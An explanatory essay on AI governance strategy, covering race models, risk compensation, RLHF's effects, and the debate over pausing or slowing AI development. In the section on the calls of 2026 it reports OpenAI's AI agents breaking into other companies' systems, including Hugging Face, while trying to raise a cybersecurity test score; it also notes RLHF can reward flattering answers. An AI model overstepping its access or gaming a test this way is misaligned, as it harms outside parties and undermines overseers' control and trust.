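- **What happens if someone withdraws?** Anthropic could rewrite its own policy without anyone else's consent. A contract, licence or law would have made that harder.

The answers to these questions are mixed for the voluntary policies of 2023. The policies helped people develop relevant skills and led to safeguards that would remain useful under a law, such as Anthropic's filters for blocking dangerous biological requests. But the companies could withdraw at any time and had no obligation to support a law by any date. Campaigners could have asked at the time for limits on withdrawal and a commitment to support a law by a set date, without knowing how the politics would turn out.

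### Could AI make lock-in much stronger?

Ordinary lock-in weakens over time. Typists retire, officials change their minds, and a dictator's successor may not share his aims. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. An institution could store a detailed description of its goals in digital form, with enough copies to correct errors. It could put AI systems that shared those goals in charge of its army and administration, and regularly compare them with the stored originals to catch drift. They thought such an institution could plausibly keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years or longer if no outside power could defeat it.

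If bad government could become permanent, an early step that raises the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point could do more harm than any good it brings in the next decade.

There are good reasons to doubt the argument. It assumes that engineers can make AI systems keep to fixed goals, which they can't yet reliably do. It also assumes a power with no serious rivals, but many regimes that expected to last forever underestimated their rivals. The people in charge might also prefer to stay free to change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued mainly that such stability is feasible, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely.

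AI could also loosen some kinds of lock-in. Offices keep old software because rewriting it is expensive, and regulators keep old forms because everybody knows how to fill them in. An AI system that could rewrite the software in an afternoon, or convert ten thousand reports to a new format, would remove much of the reason to keep either. Similarly, the QWERTY keyboard layout would matter less to people who dictate.

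Someone checking an early step should worry more about who gains control than about technical standards, which AI may make easy to change. A government can probably replace the wrong template for safety reports. But if it has handed its courts and police to one company's AI systems, the people who would have to reverse that decision may no longer have the power to do so.

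## Checking how competitors respond

Competitors' reactions can also turn a real safety improvement into a loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the only project trying to build a very powerful AI system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. Better safety methods cut this to 6%. But they also lower the cost of running such a project, so a second one starts, with the same 6% risk. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

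1 − (1 − 0.06)² = 11.6%

Each project is safer than the original was, but the public is in more danger. With two projects, the methods would have to cut each one's risk below 5.1% to bring the total under 10%.

The answer depends on whether the methods cause the second project. If that project would have started anyway, the old methods would have left a total risk of 19%, so the new ones clearly reduce risk. If the new methods create a 50% chance that it starts, the total risk is about 8.8%, and they still help. They do harm only if that chance is above 71%. A shared flaw that made both projects fail together would also bring the total closer to 6%. Someone assessing the methods therefore has to study investors and rivals as well as accidents.

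### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of this kind of competition, which several later researchers extended. It works as follows:

1. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
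3. A team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

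Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own caution while the others keep theirs. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little caution, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

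s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a caution of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Increasing the number of teams to five raises that chance to 80%, while halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to zero.

The surprising result is about information. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with full enmity. A higher μ means capability matters more relative to what a team can gain by cutting corners.

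| Maximum capability, μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak will probably lose, so it risks little by cutting corners to try to win. This leads to disaster only when a weak team wins, which requires every team to be weak. When everyone's capability is public, a strong team also cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Two strong teams can easily be close in capability, so the danger falls more slowly as μ rises.

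Even in this model, more information doesn't always raise the risk. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information, though complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50%.

### Changing the assumptions

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model. When a small lead only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, the state gains little by cutting corners, and public information becomes safer than private information. In the paper's main illustration, this happens once a lead worth a tenth of full caution wins less than about 65% of the time.

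They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's caution matters. This is more realistic for AI, because losing developers also train and test dangerous systems. The change makes the race more dangerous, because part of the benefit of a team's caution now comes in cases where its rival wins. With full enmity, no information and equal weight on both sides' precautions, each side may choose only half as much caution as before.

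Another assumption is that every precaution slows a team down. Customers will pay for some kinds of safety, such as an AI system that follows instructions, and competition can increase those. The model applies to the precautions that customers don't reward.

Finally, each team chooses its caution once and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, they can hold each other to a safe pace, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends partly on what each company expects the other to do.

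Secrecy is dangerous here because a company that can hide its newest systems for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to abandon a shared pace. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because a single announcement that two rivals are level may make both hurry, whereas continuous monitoring lets each slow down without fearing that the other is secretly pulling ahead.

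### Spending a safety gain on performance

A developer that feels safer may release more systems, and it may also make each one more capable. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, in which a developer chooses between safer systems and more capable ones. A breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance. A developer could keep its performance the same and take the whole gain as safety, but a rival may use its own gain to pull ahead in performance, and this competition can cancel the entire improvement in safety.

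This doesn't happen when developers have already pushed performance as far as they practically can. Taking more risks would gain them nothing, so the breakthrough makes their systems safer. Small safety improvements may therefore work best on reckless developers. With more careful ones, an improvement may need to be large enough to bring them to that limit before it lowers the risk.

Total risk rises when the extra performance adds more danger than the new method removes. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, shows that this can happen even with a single developer. In a simple version, the chance of survival is

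e^(−C/S)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, C is how much capability the developer uses and S is the quality of the safety methods. Suppose life without the AI is worth 1 to the developer, life with it is worth 1 + C, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The developer does best by choosing C = S − 1. In this invented example, C can't go above 3.

| Safety methods, S | Capability used, C | Chance of survival |
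|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

The first improvements to a dangerous system make it worth using, and later ones make it safer. Aircraft followed a similar course. If they still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes in total.

Such a reversal is likely when the developer would rather have no system than suffer a catastrophe, and fear of accidents is keeping it well below the capability it would otherwise use. One reader replied to Trammell that developers weren't showing much restraint, so safety work was simply good. Trammell largely agreed about 2024 but expected restraint to matter more as systems became more powerful. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models in November 2026 is restraint of this kind. A safety method that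 let the company end the pause could increase the total risk, though people would also get any benefits the models bring.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to build a risky technology, and finds that their choices change at certain levels of risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version it can build if that version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only if the state that was behind catches up. Below 17%, they always use it. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% by making the technology safer therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, although further safety improvements reduce the risk again.

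Enmity between competitors never makes this race safer. But safety improvements are more likely to help bitter rivals, because they may already be using their riskiest systems and so be unable to respond by taking more risks.

The evidence on how often people respond this way is mixed. Trammell cites a 1975 study that found drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but notes that many later studies of other activities found little or no such effect. The evidence for offsetting is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race. Modeling Cooperation considers a full reversal very unlikely in practice, because its model produces one only under quite restrictive assumptions. A funder should usually expect competitors to offset part of a safety gain, and should look for the conditions above before concluding that they will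 more than offset it.

### Does a shared danger restrain rivals?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every developer gives none of them a reason to slow down. Each developer would lose the same amount in a catastrophe whether it waited or moved first, so the size of that loss doesn't affect its decision. The result wouldn't hold if waiting made a catastrophe less likely, as it does for Fudenberg and Koh's companies.

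Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much competition between developers affects their speed and the risk of catastrophe. In his main scenario, three racing developers go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all followed one speed rule designed for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Part of the difference in risk arises because each developer ignores the danger it imposes on the others, but about 65% comes from the contest for commercial leadership (the average of two ways of calculating the share).

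Gan also tested a rule that makes every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%. The risk falls only to 53.6%, because the developers still have a reason to race. These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore can't show that real competition is that strong.

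The number of rivals can change the effect of a policy too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when there are more companies, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make catastrophe more or less likely depending on the number of companies. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety where there are few companies, because they then have enough for both speed and precautions. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in such a market.

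Rivals may respond by waiting rather than hurrying. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes companies that delay releasing their systems to learn from a competitor's experience. A funder could be equally wrong to assume that every safety improvement speeds up a race or that none does.

### Training from human feedback

The most disputed real case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano led the 2017 paper that introduced an early version of the method. He worked on it as alignment research, but OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which made language models useful to a mass audience.

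In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) stood by the work, though he didn't think RLHF research was automatically good. He saw the method as a "basic solution" that would let researchers move on to harder alignment problems, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. He thought its commercial effect was small because training models to imitate good answers written by people worked nearly as well, and because others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also expected safety researchers to contribute little to the field's overall progress, since they were a small part of it and weren't trying to speed it up.

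One reader replied to Christiano that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The reader guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities about as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, disputed the claim that others would have done the same work. It argued that few researchers worked at the cutting edge and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so nobody should assume that someone else would soon have come up with a missing idea.

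The particular people involved matter more here than a general view of markets. Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's post pointed out that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialized in reinforcement learning and would probably have tried RLHF or something equally good. A long delay without the original research is therefore unlikely. But this also weakens the case for that research, because the safety benefits of RLHF would probably have come soon anyway. Both the harm and the benefit of the research then depend on how much sooner RLHF arrived because of it.

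Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early work brought useful chatbots forward by six months and let alignment researchers study a realistic training method two years sooner. The exchange was worthwhile if a month of that study was worth more than a quarter as much as delaying chatbots by a month. Christiano and his critics disagree about all of these quantities.

Christiano seems to have underestimated the commercial effect. ChatGPT drew in enormous investment, and RLHF helped make it popular. But ChatGPT also used a newer model than GPT-3, was trained on example conversations, and had a free, simple chat page. Nobody released an otherwise identical chatbot without RLHF at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the boom RLHF caused.

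The effect on safety is also mixed. RLHF made models much better at doing what users meant and at refusing many dangerous requests. But it rewards answers that people approve of, which may be flattering or wrong, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. Trammell suggests that by making models more reliable, RLHF may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. We can't tell from sales figures and safety tests how to separate that effect from ordinary commercial pressure, or whether experience with RLHF will help researchers control far more powerful systems.

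### Questions to ask about a proposal

Suppose a foundation is considering a grant for software that would shorten the testing of a new model for dangerous abilities from eight weeks to two. Before paying for it, the foundation can ask three questions.

1. Who saves effort because of it? A developer that tests every model saves six weeks each time. One that has never tested saves nothing, but might start now that testing is cheap. A new company might also enter the market because it can finally afford the tests its customers demand. The foundation should estimate how many developers of each kind there are.

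2. What will they do with the saving? This depends on why they test. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes developers that will accept a certain cost for the sake of safety from those responding to outsiders, such as regulators or the public. A developer of the first kind might keep the eight weeks and run four times as many tests. One that only has to satisfy a regulator will probably run the same tests and release its model six weeks earlier. The fixed testing period suggested earlier would prevent this.

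3. Can rivals see it? If competitors notice only that a developer is releasing models faster, they may skip their own tests to keep up. If an outside auditor confirms that the developer still spends eight weeks on testing, they have less reason to hurry. Sharing the software with every developer would prevent any of them from gaining a lead through it, but they might all release their models sooner. The foundation should therefore settle how developers will prove what they did with the saved time before it decides how widely to share the software.

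## Slowing AI development: when the effect depends on size and timing

A slowdown in AI development that reduces risk at one length or date can increase it at another. So the people who assume that slower is safer are not always right, and neither are those who assume that delay leads to preventable deaths and helps the least careful developers. Few people object if one developer tests a model for eight weeks instead of two, but slowing the whole field for years is far more controversial.

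### Yearly risk and transition risk

Some dangers grow with time. Every year that people live with nuclear weapons, or with the means to engineer diseases, adds a little to the chance of disaster. Other dangers come with a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligent system, and end if the step goes well. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Nick Bostrom introduced this distinction in *Superintelligence* and that Toby Ord later used the name "transition risk" for the second kind. Hurrying shortens people's exposure to yearly risk, but it doesn't make a transition safer.

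A delay adds yearly risk and may lower transition risk. The chance of survival is

(1 − yearly risk)^years × (1 − transition risk)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Transition risk | Yearly risk while waiting | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20% | none | 80% |
| Five-year delay, time used well | 15% | 0.2% | 84% |
| Five-year delay, abrupt restart | 22% | 0.2% | 77% |

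Both delays last five years. In the bottom row, companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during the delay, then rush to use everything at once when it ends. AI becomes far more capable within months, so researchers have little time to find faults in one system before the next arrives.

At this low yearly risk, a five-year delay helps if it lowers the transition risk below 19.2%. If it lowers the transition risk to 15%, it helps as long as the yearly risk is under about 1.2%.

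McAleese concluded in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to other existential risks, and tends to increase it otherwise. But a high risk from AI is a reason to wait only if waiting lowers it. If the risk from AI is 50% and ten years of work wouldn't change it, a ten-year delay only adds ten years of exposure to the other risks.

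*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a more precise rule from a 2021 model by Binder. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk. For instance, if another year of work would raise the chance of a safe transition from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, waiting is worthwhile if the yearly risk is below about 1.2%.

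### When faster growth makes people safer

In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a model, which he later developed with Philip Trammell, in which faster economic growth can lower total risk. In Bostrom's summary of the 2020 version, people can already build technologies that could destroy civilization, but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing this. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives while staying alive remains as valuable as ever, so they spend more of their income on safety. Faster growth therefore shortens the dangerous period, and it can improve the chance of long-run survival even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

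Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dangerous period would last 100 years with a risk of 0.3% a year. The chance of getting through it is then 74%. If faster growth cuts the period to 50 years but raises the yearly risk to 0.4%, the chance rises to 82%. If faster growth instead raises the yearly risk to 0.6%, the benefit disappears.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- Most of the danger has to come from time spent at a dangerous level of technology. If it comes from the transition to superintelligence, getting there sooner doesn't reduce it.
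- Somebody has to spend the new wealth on safety. A single sensible planner would, but developers racing one another may not.
- The spending has to work. Suppose the economy doubles, which doubles the danger, and safety spending quadruples. If quadrupling the spending cuts the danger by three quarters, the yearly risk halves. If it cuts the danger by only 30%, the yearly risk rises by 40%.
- Growth has to speed up protective technology as well as dangerous technology.

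*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world where nobody reduces the danger, and the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption. If extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer, a planner choosing for society would essentially never accept transformative AI in this world. In Aschenbrenner's model, the same loss of value leads rich societies to pay for safety. People who agree about how quickly extra consumption loses value can therefore still disagree about growth if they disagree about whether money can buy safety from AI.

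### The case for launching early

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He argues that building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people every day and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

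(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, but many people wouldn't accept average life expectancy as a guide to such a bet. A bet with a 96% chance of killing everyone at once would still raise it from 40 years to 56.

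Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the launch safer. The best delay in his model is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because waiting soon becomes unnecessary, and very slow progress also favours one because waiting barely reduces the risk.

In a simplified version of this calculation, the answer depends heavily on whose survival counts. If safety work shrinks the transition risk at a steady rate k, and the yearly risk is h, waiting is worthwhile until the transition risk has fallen to h / (h + k). The table assumes that the transition risk starts at 20% and that the restart isn't abrupt. The 2.5% yearly risk is an average person's chance of dying from any cause, given a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The 0.2% yearly risk is the invented chance, from the first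 example, that humanity is destroyed.

| Time for safety work to halve the transition risk | Best wait at 2.5% a year | Best wait at 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | None | None |
| 10 years | None | 28 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 14 years |
| 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival could agree on every fact in the second row and still differ by 28 years.

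The 2.5% annual death rate also overstates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rate is this low because most people have many years left before their risk of dying becomes high. At 2.5% a year, the five-year delay that cuts the transition risk to 15% would lower an average person's chance of living to see a safe launch from 80% to 75%. At 0.8% a year, it would raise that chance to 82%, so the delay changes from harmful to beneficial even if only people alive today count.

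Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. But it favours an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better than life today. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

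The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, which were central to his earlier work, and largely ignores what people want apart from their own well-being. Haggstrom expects that most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a substantial risk that everyone dies. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

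Bostrom limits *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to existing people. In a note to the online version, he says he originally planned to include an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk but might never write it. The paper alone is therefore no basis for a policy. It does show that delay results in a large loss of life, which supporters of a slowdown should include in their estimates. It also helps explain why a developer might launch sooner than the public would want. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

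### The 2023 debate about pausing

In 2023 an open letter signed by thousands of AI scientists and executives asked companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. Even many people who feared that AI could destroy the world opposed the pause. They made four main arguments.

One argument was about accumulated computing power, often called a compute or hardware overhang. A ban on training larger models doesn't stop chips from improving. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a company can afford doubles every year, and that better methods also double what it can do with a given amount of power each year. After a two-year pause, the company's next model could use sixteen times as much effective computing power as its last. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level in smaller steps and could have corrected mistakes along the way. Tom Davidson's criticism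 of Plan A, that growing stocks of chips would make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous, is a version of this argument.

Opponents also said that the most careful developers would be the most likely to obey a pause, so less careful ones would catch up. They argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. These researchers had mostly worked on theory before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and opponents thought a pause would push them back to it.

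Finally, opponents worried about what enforcement would require. One put the chance of permanent tyranny under a worldwide enforced pause at 30–40%, and the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1–2%. At those odds, a pause would create a much larger risk than the one it was meant to prevent. But the tyranny estimate assumes that enforcement would probably need something close to a world government. Supporters of an AI treaty pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has relied on inspections and has mostly worked without a world government.

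Supporters also complained that opponents were attacking a proposal nobody was making. The supporters wanted governments to start monitoring large computing centres and negotiating a treaty, which would then restrict dangerous systems until developers could show they were safe. Opponents replied that if the treaty never came, the result would be a partial pause with all its disadvantages. Both points are fair, because a measure's value includes the chance that it leads to a global agreement, but calling it the start of one doesn't make that agreement likely.

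Some participants preferred a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the leading developers' lead over their rivals. During the pause, researchers would have the most useful models to study. But perhaps nobody would recognise the right moment to start or know how long the lead was.

Even so, timing can matter so much that waiting to pause is better than pausing early, even if developers will probably miss the later moment. Suppose two years of work on today's models would cut the transition risk by 1 percentage point, and two years of work on models just short of danger would cut it by 6. If developers can pause only once, waiting is better unless the chance of missing the later moment altogether is more than 83%. These numbers are invented, and the advantage of waiting shrinks if work on weaker models turns out to be almost as useful.

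### The calls of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. AI researchers, some of them from OpenAI, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026).

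*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

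Amodei wants to slow progress without halting it. If a dangerous level of capability is two years away, halving the pace adds two years, and researchers can study steadily better models throughout. Companies also have no single restart date to prepare for. But a limit on pace is harder to check than a halt, because inspectors need an agreed measure of progress as well as a way to detect large training runs.

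*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported some form of coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, saying that every developer already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely and would face significant liability for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to letting a handful of companies control it.

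Zuckerberg's argument works best for accidents that hurt a developer's own customers, who can sue or leave. It works poorly for catastrophes, because the developer would bear only a tiny part of the harm and no court could make it pay for the rest. Both sides have commercial interests. A slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips, while a common speed limit could protect the position of leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

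AI companies that agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law. Lawfare quotes one leading company as saying it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. That achieves little if the companies' lawyers won't let them discuss a slowdown with each other. Government help isn't assured either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that American legislation had largely stalled and that President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, though the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, might pass a bill.

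In his November essay, Amodei explained why he wants a speed limit on AI that improves AI, not a halt. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. This leaves open what should happen if building AI safely is possible but takes ten years rather than two.

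### Is stopping too much a small mistake?

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation. She thinks the worst that badly designed rules will usually do is slow AI by accident. She also sees little risk of a halt lasting for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

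Later that month, wolajacy (2026) argued the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk, and doubts that development would easily resume after a pause. Much of the recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, and investors are easily frightened. If a pause ended that growth, AI would advance only as fast as chips improved.

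Their disagreement depends on how much a halt would change the chances of extinction and of never restarting, and on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction loses the whole value of the future and never restarting loses 90% of it. A halt that cuts the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points is then worthwhile unless it adds more than about 5.6 points to the chance of never restarting. If never restarting loses only half of the future's value, the limit is 10 points. Grace's view that a permanent halt is unlikely therefore supports her view that too much stopping is a minor mistake, and if the first view is wrong, the second could be too.

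The argument is also stronger about the length of a slowdown than about its design. The five-year delay with an abrupt restart slowed AI down and still lowered the chance of survival by 3 points. A rule that restrains only the most careful developers could do the same. Both are failures of regulation, and more caution by the companies it covers would not fix them.

People who oppose pauses sometimes combine two fears that conflict. An overhang requires companies to keep buying chips and improving methods while they can't use them for larger models. An AI winter, a long period of little investment, requires them to lose interest. One pause can't fully cause both. If companies could still serve existing models to customers, they could keep buying chips for that purpose, which would make a sudden restart more likely. Banning that use too would make a winter more likely. Critics should say which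 outcome they expect from the particular pause they are discussing.

### How would a pause end?

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour a treaty that would stop dangerous AI development without a fixed end date. Supporters of Plan A object that the treaty has no exit plan and would slow safety research on advanced models. Some of them have played war games in which such agreements often broke down, so they don't want to depend on one for thirty years.

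Defenders of the treaty reply that it would let an international body relax the rules once developers had convincing evidence that a system was safe. By then, they argue, people would know far more than anyone drafting the treaty today. They also point out that their plan includes eventually building superintelligence. Supporters of Plan A answer that once the body started approving more powerful systems, it would be running something very like Plan A.

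A procedure for lifting a ban is useful, but having one doesn't mean anyone would use it. A body that needs every major power's consent might never approve anything, while one that needs only a simple majority might approve a system too soon. The ban's drafters can decide who votes, what share must agree, and whether the limits rise in stages, and leave the technical tests to later experts.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a more pessimistic argument from antra, a contributor at Anima Labs. Antra argues that states would be much more tempted to cheat with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a secret AI system is useful all the time, while a secret weapon has little everyday use and can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Antra doubts that any agreement could prevent secret training for more than three or four years, and expects politics to make lifting a pause nearly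 impossible. Antra also warns that regulation written in fear after an incident might permanently damage alignment research.

One participant in the exchange began as an advocate of a pause and became more cautious. He still thought a slowdown could work if people planned it carefully in advance and shifted resources from making AI more capable to making it safer. Antra replied that such a plan needs many things to go right and that a single serious weakness is enough to ruin it.

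If cheating starts three years into a pause, the pause has still provided three years of research, and the cheaters may begin well behind. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on what researchers did with that time and how dangerous the pause's collapse was. By antra's own estimates, a ten-year pause is a poor plan, but a two-year pause might not be.

### What each side has to show

Much of the argument about slowing AI is inconclusive because people defend or attack "a pause" without specifying what it would involve. Four details determine most of a pause's effect.

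| | Supporters need to explain | Opponents need to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which developers, countries and chips it covers, and how inspectors would detect cheating | Who would carry on, and how soon they could overtake the rest |
| Length | Why it should last this long, rather than half or twice as long | Whether every length does harm, or only some |
| Use of the time | Which work would lower the transition risk, and who would do it | Why that work would fail, or go just as well without a slowdown |
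| Ending | Who decides to resume, on what evidence, and how quickly | Why the restart would be abrupt, or would never happen |

Opponents of a pause also have to defend the alternative. Showing that a pause has a 30% chance of failure doesn't help their case if continuing at full speed is more dangerous.

### Finding where the sign changes

An assessor can find which lengths of slowdown help or harm by estimating the transition risk after several delays, combining each estimate with the yearly risk over that delay, and comparing the results with no delay. The next table again uses invented numbers. Safety work cuts the original 20% transition risk by a tenth each year, and the yearly risk is 0.2%. In the middle column, unused chips and methods add 1 percentage point to the transition risk for each year of delay. In the right-hand column, a scramble when the pause ends adds 3 percentage points,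 however long the pause was.

| Length of the pause | Survival if chips pile up | Survival if there is a scramble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| 2 years | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| 5 years | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| 10 years | 81.4% | 88.2% |
| 15 years | 78.5% | 90.1% |

If chips pile up, the best length for the pause is between five and six years. Each year after the sixth makes things worse, although a pause of up to nearly thirteen years is still better than none. Officials deciding whether to extend the pause should therefore ask whether another year would help, even if the pause has done more good than harm so far.

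If there is a scramble, a one-year pause does harm and a two-year pause helps slightly. A parliament divided between a five-year pause and no pause might compromise on one year, which would produce a worse result than either side wanted.

An assessor who can't tell which column is closer to the truth can look for a design that avoids both problems. Limits on new chips would reduce the pile-up, and a ceiling on training that rises in small steps would prevent a scramble. With neither problem, a five-year delay in this example would give an 87% chance of survival. The limits would have to cover nearly all developers, though, because a rival that kept buying chips and training larger models could reach the dangerous transition before the safety work was finished.

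## A decision worked through: should a leading developer stop alone?

In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops frontier AI development without waiting for others to agree. The usual objection is that its rivals would carry on. Some people think the most careful developers should stop anyway, and in the autumn of 2026 their view set off a long public argument. Most participants fear that AI could kill everyone and would welcome a global pause, but they disagree about what one company should do in the meantime.

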